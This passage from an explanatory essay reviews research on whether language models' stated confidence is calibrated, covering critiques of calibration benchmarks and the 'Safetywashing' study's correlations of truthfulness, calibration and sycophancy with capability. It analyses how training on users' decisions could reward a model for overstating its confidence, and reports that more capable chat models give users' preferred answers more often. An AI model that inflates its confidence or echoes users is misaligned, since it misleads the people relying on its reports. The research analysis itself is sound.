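The second complaint is that the tests mostly leave out aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more knowledge wouldn't remove. For example, two patients with identical symptoms may have different illnesses, one flu and the other allergies, and knowing more about the symptoms wouldn't tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from the model's own limitations. Only one of the 22 benchmarks included aleatoric uncertainty on purpose. The rest have a single right answer to each question, so they can't show whether a model gives sensible probabilities when the outcome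 is open, as it is in the economic forecasts that Lin and colleagues gave as a reason for wanting calibration. Devic and colleagues also found that only 10 of the 19 papers whose methods learn from data tested them on data unlike their training data, a test that P(IK) had often struggled with in 2022.

The third is that a good calibration score may not lead to better decisions. Most of the papers report measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, and few test the method on people. Devic and colleagues cite research on older kinds of AI in which people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated. They also cite a proof that calibrated predictions are suboptimal when combined with a person's own judgement, unless they relate to that judgement in a particular way.

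They make eight recommendations, which come down to this:

- Test methods on realistic and varied tasks, including ones like summarization and writing code where answers aren't simply right or wrong.
- Include questions with aleatoric uncertainty, and data unlike the training data.
- Run studies with people, to find out which measures predict better decisions and how best to present uncertainty.

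Devic and colleagues anticipate the objection that simple benchmarks are a necessary first step and that studies with people are slow and expensive. They respond that research on explaining AI decisions also began as a technical subject, and changed course after studies showed that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. They also cite a hospital system for detecting sepsis that performed poorly in use, after which doctors and nurses trusted it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions.

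This seems right as advice on how to help users, although most of the evidence about uncalibrated advice comes from systems that give a bare prediction, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that explains itself. But the remedy could move the field further from honesty. Suppose people discount what an AI tells them and end up with a confidence halfway between 50% and the number it states. If a model is 70% sure and says so, they end up 60% sure. If it says 90%, they end up 70% sure, which is the right level of confidence, and they would probably make better decisions. Training the model on the quality of users' decisions would therefore reward it for overstating its confidence, which by Lin and colleagues' definition misrepresents its internal state.

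### Is calibration a safety measure?

Safety researchers have raised a different worry, that some safety measures only measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this for many safety benchmarks, including ones for truthfulness and calibration. The paper uses the term for presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. The Center for AI Safety led the work, and Hendrycks, whom both 2022 papers thank, contributed the idea.

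They compared 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, in three steps:

1. Score every model on a dozen tests of general ability, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescale each test to the same average and spread.
2. Find the single weighted combination of these tests along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, and each model's position on it is its capabilities score.
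3. Rank the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

A correlation of 100% would mean that the safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as general ability does. For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 68%. The researchers treat anything below 40% as low.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with general ability among the chat models and 83.1% with the amount of computation used to train them. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who also wrote the GPT-3 study, had created TruthfulQA, and it had become a common test of truthfulness and deception. But a developer could raise a model's score just by making the model bigger. Ren and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA, as researchers currently use it, measures nearly the same thing as accuracy.

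For calibration, the answer depended on the measure. The researchers compared each model's calibration with its accuracy on the same questions, rather than with its capabilities score. They used the Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error. The second is like ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, chat models on MMLU | Correlation with accuracy, image classifiers |
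|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |

So it is only partly true that calibration is independent of capability. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together. If a model gives the same confidence to every answer in a bin,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

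The second term gets smaller as the accuracy in each bin approaches 0% or 100%, so a model that gets nearly everything right has a low Brier score almost automatically. The table below applies the formula to the three hypothetical models from the start, each right 60% of the time, and to Model D, which is right 95% of the time and gives every answer 95% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
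|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60% on everything) | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B (90% or 15%) | 60% | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| C (half of B's confidence) | 60% | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.229 |
| D (95% on everything) | 95% | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Model D has by far the best Brier score, yet its confidence gives no indication of which of its answers are wrong. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the calibration error for comparing models. They accept that the Brier score can work for comparing methods on a single model, as Lin and colleagues did when they kept GPT-3's answers fixed. From one generation of models to the next, the Brier score may improve only because the newer models answer more questions correctly.

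The low correlation for calibration error is also uncertain. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 20% is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −20% and 55%. The result is more convincing because the correlation was also low for the base models (2.5%) and for the image classifiers. It may be compatible with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models were better calibrated, because they compared four sizes of one model, all trained in the same way, whereas Ren and colleagues compared models that many developers had trained differently. Scale may well improve calibration when everything else stays the same, and differences in training may hide the effect. For example, Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models.

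If calibration error is mostly independent of general ability, that makes it more useful as a safety measure. Developers could not expect scaling alone to improve it, so they would find it hard to pass off scaling as safety work. Ren and colleagues warn, however, that a low correlation with general ability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Models A, B and D all have a calibration error of zero, but only Model B's confidence helps in choosing which answers to trust. AUROC distinguishes Model B from the other two, but Ren and colleagues did not test how closely AUROC follows general ability.

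Ren and colleagues' results on sycophancy may matter more for honesty. Sycophancy tests measure how often a model repeats the answer that the user seems to prefer. More capable chat models did worse, with a correlation of −66.8%. A model that could give the right answer but gives the user's answer instead is misreporting what it represents internally, and a calibration test on neutral questions would miss this. They suggest that results like this one could lead to better honesty benchmarks that separate honesty from how much a model knows.
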